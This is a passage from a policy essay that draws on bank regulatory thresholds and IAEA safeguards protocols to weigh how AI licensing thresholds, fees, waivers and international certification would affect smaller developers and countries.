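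If an AI law exempts a fast-growing developer in a middle tier from audits and relies on officials to notice trouble, those officials need the staff, information and authority to intervene.

### Raising the thresholds in 2025 and 2026

The Fed is nevertheless planning further relief. In June 2025, Bowman called for thresholds that reflect growth and inflation, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In January 2026, she suggested linking them to nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that this would raise the thresholds by 41.8%, to the following figures.

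| Current threshold | After a 41.8% increase |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $142 billion |
| $250 billion | $355 billion |
| $700 billion | $993 billion |

By September the Fed was considering raising the threshold for some duties from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and the threshold for its $700 billion tier to almost $1 trillion, according to the Reuters story. It can't change every threshold itself, because Congress set the one for stress tests at $100 billion and the one for the stricter standards at $250 billion. Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reports that Senator Katie Britt planned a bill to index bank thresholds. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Fed was still developing its own proposal, which would adjust thresholds every five years.

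She argues that an unchanged dollar threshold adds to a bank's burden even when its risk and its share of the economy stay the same. Some thresholds have not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and she says this hurts small banks most. Congress has already helped some of them through a new law, which regulators carried out in September by raising the asset limit for less frequent examinations from $3 billion to $6 billion. Eligible banks can be examined every 18 months, and must still meet the same safety standards.

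The higher thresholds would mainly help much larger banks. U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC and Truist are closest to $700 billion, and one analyst quoted by Banking Dive thinks U.S. Bank's parent has been selling assets to delay reaching it. A banking executive told Reuters that a higher threshold would help such banks compete with the four largest consumer banks. But people familiar with the plan also expect more mergers among mid-sized banks, which would leave fewer potential challengers.

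The largest banks could also benefit from indexing. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Christopher Waller supported applying it to the extra capital required of globally important banks, and adjusting for at least part of the past growth that the rules had ignored. An AI law meant to protect smaller firms could therefore limit indexing to the lower thresholds.

### Ways to soften a cliff

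#### Phasing duties in

A gradual phase-in avoids a sudden jump in cost at the threshold. The table assumes that a bank earns 1% on its assets and that a rule costs $10 million a year once fully in force. The rule either applies in full at $10 billion in assets or phases in evenly between $10 billion and $15 billion.

| Assets | Profit without the rule | Profit with a sudden start | Profit with a phase-in |
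|---|---|---|---|
| $9.9 billion | $99 million | $99 million | $99 million |
| $10.1 billion | $101 million | $91 million | $100.8 million |
| $11 billion | $110 million | $100 million | $108 million |
| $15 billion | $150 million | $140 million | $140 million |

With the phase-in, each extra $1 billion in assets adds $10 million in profit and only $2 million in costs, so growth is profitable at every step. Payments are easy to phase in, but a firm cannot carry out a fifth of an audit. For duties like this, legislators can instead vary the frequency, for example by requiring an AI audit every other year at first and every year once a developer is larger.

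#### Averaging over several years

Under the 2010 law, the stress tests applied only to banks that had stayed above $10 billion for four quarters in a row. A multi-year average similarly prevents one unusual quarter from triggering new duties. It also gives a firm time to prepare, but the duties still start all at once when the average crosses the threshold.

But averages lag behind fast growth. Suppose a bank has $40 billion, $70 billion, $120 billion and $210 billion in assets at the end of four successive years. Its assets pass $100 billion in the third year, but its three-year average is then $77 billion. The average passes $100 billion a year later, when the bank is about as large as SVB was. AI companies can grow even faster. A developer with revenues of $200 million, $800 million and $3.2 billion in successive years would remain below the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold for 36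 months.

#### Indexing

Indexing stops inflation and economic growth from slowly pushing ordinary firms into a higher tier. It doesn't shrink the jump in duties at the threshold, so firms will bunch below the new threshold instead. It can also delay oversight of a fast-growing firm. A bank growing as fast as SVB, which tripled in size in two years, would take about nine months to go from $100 billion to $150 billion.

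For AI, indexing suits revenue and spending thresholds, which are set in dollars, better than compute thresholds. Automatic indexing would also leave less room for lobbying than the FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may raise thresholds but not lower them.

#### Moving risky firms up a tier

American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks* reports that Bowman has criticised thresholds that depend on assets alone and ignore a bank's activities and risks. The Fed's large-bank tiers already take some risks into account. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* explains that a bank with more than $100 billion in assets must follow the $700 billion tier's rules if its cross-border activity exceeds $75 billion. Other triggers, including more than $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, bring in the $250 billion tier's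 rules.

These triggers let a law spare most mid-sized firms while covering the riskiest, but they catch only the risks their designers had in mind. None of them counted uninsured deposits, SVB's main vulnerability. Supervisors can fill such gaps if they are allowed to move a firm into a stricter tier, and the 2018 law gave the Fed that kind of power over banks above $100 billion. However, SVB's supervisors had trouble acting even on weaknesses they had already identified.

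Discretion also creates uncertainty for entrants and encourages lobbying by incumbents. An AI authority could reduce both by publishing what evidence would move a developer into a stricter tier, such as a failed test for dangerous capabilities, and by offering a quick appeal. The stricter duties could apply during the appeal to avoid delays like those at SVB.

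## Lighter duties under international agencies

No international body licenses AI developers, but researchers have proposed agencies that would set standards for national licences and check that governments enforce them. Such an agency would have to decide which countries and companies should have lighter duties and how to check that they qualify. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with that problem since the 1970s.

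### The small quantities protocol

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must report their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors verify it. Many have almost none and can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends some of these duties. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that a country is eligible if it holds minimal quantities of nuclear material and keeps none in a nuclear facility.

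The original 1974 terms suspended most reporting and all inspections. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) point out in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that a country did not have to file an initial report of its nuclear material, so the IAEA could not verify that the country qualified. In effect, the agency granted the protocol unless it already had information that cast doubt on the country's eligibility. A country with undeclared uranium could have used the protocol to keep inspectors away.

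In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the system and approved a new text, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The revised protocol suspends fewer duties and restores the duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. Each country that already had the old protocol had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters.

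Twenty years later, on 30 June 2025, 86 countries had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original, or 13% of the countries in the lighter tier (IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025)). In June 2026, the EU was still urging the remaining countries to update or give up their protocols (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026)). If the original protocols had carried an expiry date, these countries would have had to accept the new terms or return to full safeguards.

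Countries that keep the original protocol now risk going without the IAEA's annual conclusion about their nuclear material. For 2024 the agency drew conclusions for 175 of 190 countries, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. Nobody has accused these countries of cheating on that basis, but the agency cannot vouch for them.

Saudi Arabia announced in September 2023 that it would leave the lighter tier by giving up its protocol and accepting full safeguards. Its first reactor, a small research reactor in Riyadh, was nearly complete, and putting nuclear material into it would have ended the exemption anyway, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023). Saudi Arabia formally requested the change in July 2024 (VOA, 2024), and it took effect on 31 December (IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi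 Arabia*). UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) attributes the decision to the country's plans for more nuclear energy.

The move took 15 months, which was acceptable because everyone knew in advance about the reactor. AI training can be faster and is harder to detect.

### Checking who qualifies

Suppose an AI agency exempted every country that declared nobody on its territory had trained a model above 10^26 operations. A government might lie, or it might not know what private companies were doing in its data centres. Under terms like those of 1974, the agency would have no right to check the declaration.

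Records of chip sales could provide a check independent of the declaration. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a registry of the most advanced AI chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits could then check for missing chips. The table shows what such records would reveal, at the chip speed used in the New York example.

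| Chips available | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The agency could safely exempt a country with 1,000 such chips from a rule that starts at 10^26, whatever its government declared. It would have to repeat the calculation as chips got faster, and check separately on companies that rent computing abroad. A threshold of 10^24 would be much harder to enforce this way, because even a small data centre could cross it within a month.

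The IAEA now uses a method of this kind for some countries. It estimates whether each possible route to material for a weapon would take a country up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of the method to 45 countries, almost all of which could expect no more inspections than before. All 45 had already accepted the agency's fullest reporting and access rules, and the agency had reached its most favourable conclusion about them. These countries got lighter treatment after opening themselves to inspection, whereas the 1974 protocol granted it in place of inspection.

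An AI agency could copy that order. Every country would file a short report on its large data centres and accept occasional inspections, but countries with little computing power would be exempt from most other duties. This would cost a small country far less than a full licensing system.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, and each country would license its own companies. They modelled it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States.

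The AI organization's standards could require a country to license frontier models, companies that train models with large amounts of computing power, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest example thresholds of 10^24 operations for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres, and would adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improved. Countries in the scheme would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, and the organization could make both bans a condition of certification.

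The example threshold would cover many small developers. At the prices in the New York example, training a model with 10^24 operations costs only about $1.4 million. Leading models now take about 1,000 times as many operations as the threshold. If the organization had adopted this threshold in 2023 and been slow to raise it, start-ups worldwide would now need licences for ordinary models.

A start-up's access to foreign markets would also depend on its government. If its country failed certification, the start-up could lose its foreign customers even if its own model was safe, while a careless competitor in a certified country could keep selling. The scheme is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. This kind of pressure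 seems to work, but a start-up might not survive if its country took ten years to comply.

Trager and colleagues propose a way for small countries to qualify sooner. At a government's request, the organization would monitor companies itself, and the government would only have to impose penalties. To illustrate the savings with invented figures, suppose a country with two developers built its own authority for $20 million a year and recovered the cost through fees. Each developer would pay $10 million, a fifth of the yearly budget of the small developer in the first section's example. If ten such countries shared a monitoring team that cost $40 million a year, each developer would pay $2 million. Sharing a team saves money wherever several countries would otherwise hire the same scarce experts.

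Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading AI companies to supervise those companies themselves, partly to protect their technical secrets. International monitors would therefore mostly visit companies in smaller countries. Those companies would have to trust an outside body with the methods that might one day let them compete with the leaders.

### Monitoring companies and controlling chips

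Belfield's proposal starts from national rules for the largest training runs and adds three international institutions. An International AI Agency would develop common safety standards and monitor companies and data centres, first remotely and perhaps later through inspections. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries that did not meet the standards from importing large quantities of the most advanced chips. The third institution would be a joint project in which the United States and its allies could train frontier models with private companies.

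The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, and Belfield says governments intend it to rise so that it covers only a few systems. On this view, international rules could focus on the five to ten largest developers, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost of training. A company training a model below the threshold would not have to notify anyone beforehand. Belfield would still have officials test models, including smaller ones, before release, so a start-up would still bear some costs.

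The faster a threshold rises, the more entrants it spares. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations, 2,000 times today's threshold of 10^26. If governments left the threshold unchanged, developers far behind the leaders would need approval. If they kept it at a tenth of the largest run, it would reach 2 × 10^28, and some models more powerful than today's best would escape the rules for large training runs. Belfield assumes that capabilities will continue to depend mainly on computing power and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that.

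The joint project could affect entrants more than any threshold. Belfield suggests that it might eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects and concentrate training at highly secure sites. Lighter duties would still help companies that trained smaller models, but no newcomer could become a leading developer independently. Belfield argues that hardly anyone could afford to anyway, since the computing facilities for the largest models may soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That may be right, but a merger of all the leading projects would remove even the chance that a rich newcomer has despite high costs.

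### Thresholds, fees and waivers

In both designs, national regulators would handle licence applications, so governments would presumably set the fees and decide who received a waiver. The table's entries on fees are inferences based on which body would handle applications.

| | Certifying countries | Monitoring companies and controlling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tiers | The organization, through standards that countries adopt | National regulators at first, then governments together through the agency |
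| Who pays for licensing | Applicants or national taxpayers | Applicants or national taxpayers |
| Who can waive licence fees | Each government | Each government |
| Who pays for international checks | Member countries, or those that ask for monitoring | Member countries |
| Who reviews thresholds | The organization, with information from leading countries | Participating governments, with the agency's help |

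Leaving waivers to governments would make a start-up's costs depend on where it was founded. The United States could easily waive fees for a hundred small developers, but a poor country might need the money to run its regulator. An international fund could pay for waivers in poorer countries. Belfield mentions a French commission's similar proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries.

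Governments would have less freedom to set thresholds. If one country exempted developers that the common standards covered, it could lose its certificate or its chip imports. This would stop countries from using weak rules to attract companies, but it would also stop a government from raising a threshold that was too low for its own start-ups. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a single American official could raise the threshold. An international agency would need a fixed date for each review and a voting rule that stopped any single government from blocking changes.

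Reviewers would also need to know how quickly algorithms were improving, which leading developers may keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could consider a standard that one country recommends without a full technical explanation. Other countries would then struggle to tell whether a low threshold addressed a real danger or protected the leading countries' companies. Trager and colleagues also mention a better source of evidence. Regulators can estimate progress without seeing the algorithms by comparing the computing power used to train models with those models' test scores.

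A compute threshold would be a new kind of rule for most countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions it studied define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea attach a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, so a start-up there may have no numerical threshold to plan around. The jurisdictions' rules are more alike in what they cover, which may explain why Demis Hassabis's more recent plan for a standards body begins with shared standards rather than licences.

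### Countries without leading developers

International licensing could entrench the advantage of a few countries as well as a few companies. Belfield acknowledges that critics could object to a chip agreement, as they do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent the limits. Exclusion would also take effect quickly, because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years.

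Who governs the agency could deepen the divide between leading countries and new entrants. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI organization could do something similar. Leading countries might refuse to join without extra influence, but that influence would let them help set the thresholds their future competitors must meet, much as established companies help write technical standards. Trager and colleagues also want other countries and civil society on the board, but seats alone would not give them the technical staff to challenge a leading country's figures.

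Belfield replies that the restrictions would affect almost no one. The restricted chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A hospital in Kenya that uses an AI model, or a company in Brazil that adapts one, would not need large quantities of them. Under the agreement, any excluded country that met the standards could import the chips.

A narrow threshold largely answers the worry about everyday burdens, but it does less about lock-in, because the few restricted chips are the ones a country needs to build a leading developer. It spares a country only until that country tries to catch up. The same is true of a start-up under a national law, but a start-up can raise money and pay for an audit, whereas a country that fails certification for political reasons may have no remedy. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave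 out China, so politics would affect membership from the start.

Trade law might offer some protection. Trager and colleagues argue that import and export bans would probably be lawful if they were necessary for safety and were not disguised protection for domestic industry. An excluded country could challenge a ban at the World Trade Organization by showing that a less restrictive measure would work as well. But such cases are slow, and governments can invoke national security.

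A faster remedy would be to write the path to membership into the agreement. The agency could publish its tests, decide on each application within a fixed time, and give reasons for any refusal, and an independent panel could review the refusal. A country that passed would have a right to buy chips. Without that right, exporting countries could still refuse to sell to it, since Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports.
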